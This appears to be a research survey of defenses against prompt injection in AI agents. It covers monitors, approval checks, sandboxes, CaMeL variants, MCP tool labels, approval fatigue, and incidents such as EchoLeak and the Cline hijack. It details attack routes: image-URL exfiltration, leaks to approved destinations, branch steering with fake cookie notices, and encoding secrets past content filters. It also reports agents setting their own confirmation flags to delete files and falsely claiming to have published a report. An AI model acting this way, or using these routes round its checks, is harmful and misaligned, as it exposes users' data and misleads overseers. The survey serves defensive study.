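| Mediated reads | Untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read | The mail program adds previews of new messages to the context by itself | illustration |
| Silent denials | A denied request has no effect that the attacker can see | A refusal appears in an error message or log that the attacker can read | Dongol |
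| Limited observation | The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the agent's internal steps | Showing the user a reply loads an image from outside | Dongol |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content | Memory carries over from one session to the next | Dongol |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to sources that count as trusted | A trusted calendar accepts invitations from outsiders | Dongol |

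An agent can leak data without making a tool call. If its reply contains the address of an image on the attacker's server, the user's own program contacts that server to display the image, and the address can carry data. If refusals are visible, an attacker can also learn a private setting by having the agent request an internal tool and checking whether an error comes back.

An agent that handles one email after another needs a fresh session for each. It has to get its tools back for each new task, and if the previous email is still in the context, the model can use the restored tools to obey it. Dongol proves that restoring the tools is safe if each round starts a fresh session and the model can't go on obeying injections forever. But an empty context isn't enough to give an agent with long-term memory a fresh session.

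AgentDojo meets two of the assumptions, complete mediation and mediated reads, by design because, according to Dongol, its software checks and executes every call and fetch. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore gives no information about how often a company's agent can bypass the monitor.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

Dongol also analyzes the case where a person must approve each outgoing message. In one example, the agent repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends it. The agent's memory also holds private data, but the plan has no step that sends it.

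Suppose Alice's approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. If the model obeys an injection after she approves but before the plan sends her reply, the private data goes to the attacker. This uses up her approval, so the monitor blocks the reply she wanted. A limit of one message per run has the same weakness, because it restricts how many messages go out but not which ones.

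If Alice instead approves the exact arguments of the call, an injected call gets through only if it sends the reply she approved. Dongol proves that this check is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the messages and their order, provided that injections call only the sending tool and the model eventually stops following them. A small timing leak remains. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected call sends that reply one step early, so an attacker who can time it learns that the two match.

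A vague confirmation dialog is a risk even for careful users, because the attack on tool approval works when they read everything on the screen and make the right decision.

### Approved address, unapproved contents

Singh and Srinivasa tested a common way of approving too little. Their coding agent has to upload a status report to an approved service. A guard checks each tool call the model proposes, including where the call would send data. A sandbox runs the agent's tools without network access and makes protected files read-only. Because the sandbox also blocks legitimate uploads, a mediator outside it delivers the requests that the guard has approved.

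In the central attack, an attacker injects an instruction for the agent to send a file containing a secret to the same service that receives the status report. The address is on the approved list, so the guard allows the request and the mediator delivers it. The guard has access to the contents, but its rule covers only the destination. The agent is allowed to send something to that service, but the service may have no right to the user's passwords.

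Singh and Srinivasa ran two main sets of tests, with 110 and 300 runs. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the unapproved server, or if a protected file changed.

| Defense | 110 runs: harmful attacks | 110 runs: benign tasks done | 300 runs: harmful attacks | 300 runs: benign tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
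| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a check on contents | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The mediator restored all the uploads that the sandbox had blocked, but it also delivered secrets in two runs of the smaller set and four of the larger. The sandbox worked correctly throughout, but the secrets left by a second route that it didn't cover.

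The check on contents refused any request that included a complete line from a sensitive file. It stopped every disclosure in the smaller set but missed two in the larger set, both from the same task. In those two, the agent sent the secret value without the name that preceded it in the file, so no complete line matched. In a separate set of 72 runs, encoding the secret also got it past this check.

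That set included the three disclosures that the researchers' detector missed. One occurred with no defense and two with only the guard, so four of the six guard-only runs were harmful, not two. A defense and the detector used to evaluate it can miss the same disclosures if both look for the secret in a familiar form.

A stricter check approves only an exact message. Singh and Srinivasa wrote a rule that allowed only a fixed public status report, with or without an attached copy of a public file. The rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter n. The agent claimed all four times that it had published the report. After the researchers changed the rule to accept such formatting differences, it allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks. This worked because they knew in advance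 what the message should say, which a company can't know for most email.

The results are limited because all the runs used one locally hosted model, and the researchers wrote the tasks, attacks and mediator themselves. The attacks were static, and each combination of task and defense ran only twice. Even for tests like these, zero harmful runs out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and zero out of 36 with up to 8%. The results can't establish how common the problem is, but a few clear cases are enough to show that approving a destination isn't sufficient.

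*DelegateGuard* (2026) similarly found that some attacks still succeeded in workflows where agents delegate work to each other. The defense reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and all 45 benign workflows still finished. All 9 leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's job includes posting comments that outsiders can read.

### Steering an agent within its plan

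A monitor can at least read the contents of an upload. It has much less information about the actions of a computer-use agent, which works from screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. A call to click at a certain point on the screen could log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is displayed there, so the monitor can check every click without being able to determine what it will do.

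*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of agent. A planner that never sees the screen writes the whole program in advance, with a branch for each expected situation. While the program runs, a separate vision model identifies what is on the screen and where to click, and an interpreter uses its output to choose branches. Injected text can't add an action to the program. But the programs have to cover many possible screens, so they average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

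An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many websites show a cookie notice, so the plan usually includes a step to find and click it. In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The agent follows the plan exactly as the user's planner wrote it, but the vision model returns the wrong location, that of the fake notice, and the agent clicks there and lands on the attacker's site. In another attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels make the vision model choose the attacker's preferred link and output a plausible reason for the choice.

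Foerster and colleagues tested two safeguards. One compares the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, and the other has a second vision model check that answer against the screenshot. The structural check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used simple advertisements, but raised false alarms on 4 of 17 harmless tasks. It failed against advertisements that contain their own page code, because these can make the fake notice look genuine in the page structure too. The second vision model flagged 5 of 10 attacks that used these advertisements, and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17 harmless tasks. The pixel attack got past both safeguards, even in a setting that accepted many false alarms.

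They left out CaMeL's label checks, which are hard to write for a tool as general as a mouse click. They also assumed that the attacker knows the user's task and can roughly predict the plan. This is reasonable for a cookie notice, which appears in nearly every browsing task. Steering a bank transfer would be harder, because the attacker would have to mislead the vision model several times in ways that fit that particular plan.

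The published utility figure, up to 57% of a leading model's performance, is based on five attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the defense solved 109 of the 339 automatically scored tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. With a fixed plan, it solved 62 of those 109 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. A user who can't tell which of the five attempts was correct gets something closer to 28%. The test left out the tasks that the undefended agent had failed, so it couldn't show whether the agent would solve any of them with a fixed plan.

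Foerster and colleagues report a 19% improvement for a smaller model, UI-TARS, but that figure compares three attempts with the defense to one attempt without it. On the first attempt, the defended version solved 51 of the 339 tasks and the undefended version solved 60. That is still a fairly small loss for an agent that has to plan without seeing the screen.

### When one agent instructs another

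Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. One agent takes the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists, each of which treats the agent that calls it as its user. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether a group of such agents is secure if each one runs CaMeL.

In one example, the user wants a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the records from a database agent, has a quarantined model summarize them, and passes the summary to a notification agent to send. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the records as untrusted data, so an instruction that an attacker planted in the database doesn't change their plans. But the coordinator puts the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats that text as the user's own words. The planner then adds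 a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

None of the three agents broke its own rules, but the untrusted label disappeared when text passed from one agent to the next, much as a memory writer can lose the source of a note. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any system that has at least two agents and one tool with untrusted output, and that lets users ask for tasks that pass tool outputs along. In every such system, some request lets untrusted data shape an agent's plan.

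Their repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if they depend on any tool's output. The data keeps its labels, and the receiving planner can't read it. The coordinator can then write "send the provided content to Julie" as the instruction and pass the summary as data.

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. The average ASR was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 cases, all caused by data that one agent passed to another as an instruction. AgentDojo's attacks weren't designed for this weakness, so the rate probably understates what an attacker who knew about the boundary between agents could do. GPT-5.5 had an ASR of zero even without a defense,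 so its results add no evidence for either version of CaMeL.

Most of the utility loss came from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered utility by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered utility by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

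The guarantee covers only systems where each agent has a single superior, not those where agents talk as equals or share memory. Branch steering is still possible, and the software inherits the flaw in CaMeL's label tracking that Garby and colleagues found.

### Tools that do more than they declare

A monitor decides whether a tool may run, and most of these defenses then assume that the tool does what its description says. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption no longer holds for agents whose users install add-ons written by strangers. In one example, an image-generation add-on contains hidden code that reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and sends it to a remote server. The monitor correctly approves the call because the user asked for an image and the policy allows image generation.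 The theft happens inside the tool, without another tool call for the monitor to check.

CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT all assume that tools are honest, and Dongol places malicious tools out of scope. Even an ordinary search engine can violate Dongol's assumptions if the attacker runs it, because the query may contain private data and the attacker reads the query before choosing the results.

A sandbox around each tool helps, because an image generator without access to the user's files can't read a key stored in them. But a sandbox can't prevent a malicious tool from misusing access it needs, such as an email add-on's ability to read mail and contact a server. Inspecting the code before installation can catch suspicious behavior but may miss code that is disguised or runs only in certain situations. Qu and colleagues therefore rate the available protection against malicious tools as partial at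 best.

They call the requirement that tools stick to their declared behavior "tool integrity" and list three others. Each action must trace back to a user instruction, data may flow only where its source permits, and irrelevant text must not sway the agent's judgment. They find no defense that achieves all four. They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the data-flow rule, which is too generous given the leaks that Garby and colleagues found in its interpreter.

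### Harm without a tool call

The requirement about judgment concerns harm that no check on tool calls can prevent. For example, a false email summary can lead a user to pay an invoice by hand, an agent reviewing a scientific paper may give it a better score because the paper calls itself widely admired, and a shopping agent may recommend a poor product because of planted reviews.

Qu and colleagues state the requirement as an equation. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its conclusion. If an attacker adds text δ that has no bearing on the correct answer, the conclusion should stay the same:

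J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted δ into the material. Separating instructions from data doesn't achieve this, because the agent has to use the data to reach a conclusion. Filters can remove some crude manipulation, but they have the same weakness against new wording as the filters in the adaptive tests. A monitor that enforced the equation would first have to determine which statements in a paper bear on its quality, and that is most of the work of reviewing it.

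## How often the assumptions hold in deployed systems

The formula for the overall breach rate uses h, the share of attacks that arrive while a defense's assumptions hold. No one has published that share for a deployed agent. The available evidence comes from surveys of public tools, one vendor's telemetry, scans of the public web and several incidents. Most of it measures how often a condition fails across tools or clicks, which can differ a lot from how often it fails under attack.

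### What tool servers declare

Most of the surveys concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A server offers the tools, and a host, such as a coding assistant or chat application, runs the model and forwards its tool calls. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool, including whether it only reads data and whether it can destroy data. If a server omits an annotation, the host should assume the riskier answer.

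The Model Context Protocol specification tells hosts to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a blog post on tool annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. According to the same post, most hosts treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, so a user who installs a stranger's server usually accepts its annotations too.

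Many tools have no annotations. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official registry. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their tools had no annotations, compared with 41.5% in an earlier, hand-picked sample. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected 98,291 tools from remote servers and found no annotations on 26.0%. But one publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools collected and annotated every one. Without that publisher, 47.2% of the tools had no annotations.

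These rates measure only how often labels exist. The best evidence on how often labels are false comes from Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry and had language models read the code of 366 tools that a simple program had flagged as possibly destructive. The models classified 269 of them as destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. After weighting, about 5% of the destructive tools had labels declaring them read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step of their own. Including destructive tools that the program missed raises the share to at least 10.6%.

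Tool descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare descriptions with code and found mismatches in 1,907 of 17,030 tools (11.2%). Of all servers, 35% had at least one such tool. In three quarters of the mismatches, the description misstated what the tool does, often by overstating it. The rest were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing a financial order but placed the order without asking.

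The true share of mismatched tools may be lower than 11%. The model missed 5 of 197 mismatches and raised false alarms on 8 of 203 consistent tools in a test on 400 tools that people had checked. Consistent tools are much more common in the full set, so false alarms make up a larger share of the model's findings there. If its error rates are the same as in the test, about a third of its 1,907 findings are wrong and about 8% of tools are mismatched.

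An earlier survey, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found substantial mismatches in about 13% of 10,240 servers. One server advertised read-only access to GitHub but contained an undocumented function for changing user information. The two surveys' percentages are not comparable, because the earlier one counted servers rather than tools and used a different method. When Shi, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt that method and ran it on their hand-checked tools, it found only 90 of the 197 mismatches.

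None of these surveys covers trust labels on data. No representative rate exists for how often deployed agents correctly label an email, a calendar entry or a shared document. The same is true of stored records. PPMF's stress test forged 10% of confirmations, but no field measurement shows whether that is high or low.

### Who asks before a tool deletes something

Under the MCP specification, a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it is unclear whether the server or the host should provide the approval step. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval, 82% to 95%). They also found that 32 of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer toolkits have no approval step by default, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 toolkits. VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed are among the seven that do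 have one.

A confirmation check can also fail when the server relies on the host to deliver it. One database server asks the user, through the host, before it deletes a database. If the host can't relay the question, the server deletes the database anyway. Cline and LibreChat, two of the hosts, don't relay such questions by default and don't ask any of their own. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask through the host by default, and 130 of them can still run when the question can't reach the user. Of those, 30 run without confirmation and 100 accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

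Models can set a tool's confirmation flag themselves while following a planted instruction. In a live test on four toolkits with default settings, the user asked an agent to delete one old note, and a planted instruction told it to delete another containing tax records. Four of five inexpensive models deleted the tax note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did. In one version of the test, the tool required a confirmation flag that the planted text did not mention. The models still set it and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions.

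Of all pairings of a sampled destructive tool with one of the 25 applications, 60.7% had no enforced human approval. The share fell to 47.5% when Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, which they assessed from documentation. These rates describe software defaults and don't measure the share of actual deletions that lack enforced approval, because every application counts equally regardless of how many people use it.

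If every host prompted users about every tool not declared safe, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. But users would see a prompt for 82.6% of the flagged tools that turned out to be harmless, up from 32.5%. The benefit depends on whether people still read the prompts when there are so many more.

### What people do with approval prompts

The most detailed figures on this come from a vendor, Anthropic, which reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every prompt might approve about as many.

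Users' settings are better evidence that people want fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly everything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that judges each tool call, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

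The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have destroyed their own files, so developers may be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of the prompts. Even so, the drop during a session is hard to explain without fatigue. Judging by the published counts, asking the tester as well as the classifier would have helped little, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

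When Anthropic introduced the classifier earlier in 2026, Claude Code still prompted users to approve every file change and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

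Anthropic supports the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share data. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

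The new default also affects defenses that rely on confirmations. A memory gate such as PPMF requires a record of the user's approval before a payment. If a classifier approves the call instead, no such record exists. The developer then has to decide whether to treat the classifier's approval as the user's. Doing so would add the classifier to the trusted base.

### Permissions in projects and toolkits

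There is less evidence about policies. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public code repositories with configuration files for coding agents and found declared permissions in only 31, or 0.3%. The paper calls this result indicative, because the files have no standard format for permissions and a few errors would noticeably change the count. Users can also set permissions outside the repository, so agents in the other 99.7% may still have run under a policy.

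Defaults differ widely between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes OpenCode as permissive by default. OpenCode lets the agent act freely inside the project folder and asks the user for permission mainly before the agent leaves the folder or reads files that typically hold passwords. It has no operating-system sandbox. When a user chooses "always allow", the permission covers only one kind of command, such as saving changes with Git, rather than the whole shell. A parallel second version of its permission system blocks by default.

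Developer toolkits leave even more to the people who use them. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic traced what LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit do after a model produces a tool call. By default, the first two find the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. Format checks can reject a malformed account number, but not a well-formed one that belongs to an attacker. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain's default path changed the shop's payout account to the attacker's.

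The Stripe toolkit can restrict the kinds of action an agent may take, and the developer can limit the access key. Within those limits, the toolkit's public code passes on the amount and customer that the model chose. Stripe's remote service may make further checks the audit could not examine. Three toolkits are too few to estimate a rate, but Yao and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample. Of their 16 toolkits, 12 offered an approval option or a place to add one, and none had approval switched on.

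A policy also depends on users saying precisely what they want, and no representative rate exists for how often they do that either. Ma and colleagues expect that most requests leave details open, but they did not measure this. In Anthropic's telemetry, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those plans were probably bad, but others may have filled in details that the user had not stated and did not want. It is therefore unclear whether ordinary work looks more like AgentDojo's tasks or the open-ended ones in AgentDyn, on which Progent nearly stopped working.

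### Four incidents

Incidents can show which assumption failed, but not how often assumptions fail. In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the planted instructions, and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser would then send the data out when it loaded the image.

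Microsoft's injection filter missed the email, but the data got out because mediation failed. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the attack used a link format the check did not cover. The browser also restricted where images could come from, but the attack went through a Microsoft address on the approved list. Singh and Srinivasa's coding agent leaked secrets in a similar way, by sending them to an approved service. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

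In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported that a package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. The package let agents send email through the Postmark service, but Postmark had not published it. Earlier versions had worked as described, but an update added the hidden copying. This broke the assumption that tools match their descriptions, so a monitor of tool calls would have detected nothing wrong.

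The policy failed in an incident involving the coding agent Cline, whose developers used a separate AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the sorting agent had permission to run shell commands. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report's title could hijack this agent and let an attacker steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Days later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorized version that installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Sorting bug reports doesn't require such broad permissions, so a narrower policy would have blocked the first step with little loss of utility.

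The fourth case is a demonstration described in the MCP maintainers' post. Researchers put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, and an agent with a calendar tool and a tool for running code acted on them. A correct trust label would have marked the description as text from an outsider. The policy was also too loose, because it allowed an agent that reads invitations from outsiders to run any code. The maintainers point out that users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so someone who reviews a single server can't see the whole risk.

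Only the Cline and postmark-mcp incidents are known to have reached real users. Researchers found EchoLeak and the calendar attack before anyone reported a victim, so those two cases show only that the attacks were possible.

### Planted instructions on public web pages

Two large scans show which prompt injections attackers and pranksters have put on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

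Few of these injections were attempts to steal anything. The full collection of 15,387 injections, which included some found through two other search services, contained only 13 attempts to extract secrets or system prompts and 157 to run destructive commands. Instructions to produce garbage and requests not to reuse personal or copyrighted material were far more common. Many site owners apparently wanted to keep automated readers away. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

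The injections rarely worked when Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarize affected pages across 5,200 trials. Smaller models followed the planted text in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rates were between 0.2% and 1.1%. An agent with tools might respond differently from a model that only writes a summary.

Google's scan of Common Crawl also found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to deter AI agents. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts. It saw few signs that attackers were using the more advanced methods from recent research.

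This evidence suggests that attackers on public web pages are usually static and not very skilled. But both scans searched for known phrases, which made them more likely to find crude injections than subtle ones. Either scan would probably have missed AutoDojo's false invoice, which contained no obvious instruction. The scans also left out email, private documents and most social media. Eight pages in a million is therefore a lower bound for one archive, and it doesn't measure how often a company's inbox receives an attack.

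### Why failures are easier to find than successes

A researcher who breaks a product can publish the attack, get a CVE number and sometimes collect a reward. When a monitor blocks a planted email, the attack gets no CVE number, and the company may not notice it. A collection of incidents therefore makes defenses look worse than they are. But successful attacks that nobody notices also go unreported, which has the opposite effect. Without a count of all attempts, there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

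Vendors could count many of the attempts, but they choose which numbers to publish. Anthropic's post lists three dangerous actions that the classifier stopped inside the company, such as an agent's attempt to post an internal report on a public site, but does not list actions that it wrongly allowed there. The approval figures are useful mainly because they reflect badly on the company's earlier default, although they also support the product change that Anthropic was announcing.

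Surveys of tool servers have a different problem, because many servers in the registry don't run. In Afsar's random sample, 37.5% failed to start for reasons other than missing credentials. A survey based on source code still counts these servers, even though they can't harm anyone. Li, Ma and colleagues found that severe mismatches largely disappeared among the most popular servers, so a typical user may face fewer of them than the overall rate implies.

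Automated scanners can also overcount problems. Chen and colleagues (2026) built a collection of running MCP servers to test security scanners, and according to Afsar, a manual check confirmed fewer than half of the alerts they sampled.

### What vendors ship and what they admit

Released products now include some external enforcement, though much of it is optional or narrow. Microsoft's version of FIDES, the most complete label-based design among them, is still an experimental feature that developers have to add to their agents. OpenAI's Codex CLI skips its approval prompt for tools whose own annotations describe them as read-only, or as both non-destructive and confined to a closed system, so a false annotation can remove the check.

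*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that controls when the agent must ask the user, which web addresses it may show and which tools it may use in sequence. Google can change these rules quickly when it learns of a new attack, without retraining a model. It also uses filters and trains its Gemini models to ignore planted instructions. The post doesn't give the default rules or an attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the protection comes from the policy engine.

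Claude Code's new default relies on a model's judgment, with some fixed rules around it. The user's permission rules still apply before a call reaches the classifier, but the software ignores rules so broad that they would let any code run. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the classifier on. But without the classifier, the same models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09%, so it had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the system under test. Rehberger designed an attack for this default mode, and it usually worked.

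The vendors don't present prompt injection as a solved problem. In its 2025 post on the Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Gavish writes that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

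## Testing and reporting a conditional claim

In the test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Code. PPMF, the memory gate, stopped all 629 attacks in the test derived from AgentDojo runs. Neither result shows that the true success rate is zero. The strength of the evidence depends on how many attacks the testers ran and how they chose them.

### What a zero rules out

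Suppose every attack has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that n attacks all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a zero has only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 30 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. If all 629 fail, the bound is 0.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same bounds. Xu and colleagues, who designed PPMF, state that their bound holds "under the evaluated distribution", which means for attacks like the ones they tested.

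The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and benchmark cases rarely are. AgentDojo's 629 cases combine 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals. If the goal alone determines whether a defense stops an attack, the benchmark has 27 independent trials and the bound is 10.5%. If the attack's wording alone determines it, and every case uses the same template, the benchmark has only one and the bound is 95%. A paper should report how many different tasks, goals and wordings it tested, as well as the total number of cases.

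### When the attacker chooses the trials

Even with independent trials, the bound applies to the average success rate over the attacks the tester might have drawn. Suppose 0.3% of the injections an attacker could write would work. A random sample of 629 would miss all of them about 15% of the time, since 0.997⁶²⁹ is about 0.15. An attacker who searches until one works can then reuse it, so an average of 0.3% offers little protection.

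The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured how much the choice of attack matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, in which the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the office suite. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the suite's user tasks and tried them on the rest, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three suites, although they were designed only for the office suite.

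Repetition also raised the average success rate across five attacker goals, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. As with Claude Opus 4.5, the rise is too small for every case to have been equally hard. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately for this reason, and because the goals differ in how harmful they are. An overall ASR counts hijacking an agent to send a harmless email the same as hijacking it to run a malicious program.

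That model is now old, but a later competition found the same weakness in all 13 leading models it tested. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, and each model failed at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. A tester with a small budget may therefore get more from attacks developed against a robust model than from stock attacks on a weak one.

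No simple formula gives an upper bound on an adaptive attacker's success rate. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense setups against an attacking model that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. A filter in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The formula for independent attacks would give an upper bound of 0.02%, but it doesn't apply here because the attacker built new attacks from the results of old ones. The result is still good evidence for the filter, because a long search found no leak. To interpret such a result, a reader needs to know what the attacker knew, how many attempts it had and whether it was still making progress when it stopped.

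### Two defenses with the same zero

A zero can also have different causes. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) classifies defenses by their basis for deciding that an action is safe. The idea is that a defense will fail in the way its basis fails.

| Level | Basis of the decision | Example | Expected failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A model's own judgment | A prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in data | The attacker persuades the model |
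| 1 | Rules that someone wrote | A keyword filter | The attacker rewords the injection |
| 2 | Facts recorded outside the model | A log of user confirmations | The records are forged |
| 3 | One property that code can check completely, within stated limits | Information-flow control | The harm lies within what the rules allow |
| 4 | The same for a whole domain | Formal verification of smart contracts | The harm lies outside the properties that someone encoded |
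| 5 | Everything, without limits | None, because Yin considers it impossible | |

Yin built a small test agent that stores outside content in memory and then acts on it. The main tests ran DeepSeek-chat on 30 malicious scenarios, each in 12 attack variants, and 20 harmless ones. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, such as a payment ledger or a file.

Two of the four defenses were typical model-side measures: a hardened prompt, which told the agent not to follow outside instructions, and a keyword filter. The others were a confirmation gate, which required a recorded approval for every risky call, and a parameter sandbox, which restricted the arguments of each call, for example to approved recipients. Yin also tested the defenses in pairs.

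| Defense | ASR | Model proposed the harmful call | Harmless tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Hardened prompt | 0% | 21.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Parameter sandbox | 6.7% | 49.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Gate and sandbox | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Hardened prompt and filter | 0% | 23.3% | 0 of 20 |

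Both pairs have an ASR of zero, but one completes every harmless task and the other completes none. The attacks also failed at different points. With the gate, the model proposed the harmful call about half the time and ordinary code blocked it. With the hardened prompt, the model still proposed the call in more than a fifth of cases, but mostly left out the arguments the call needed to run.

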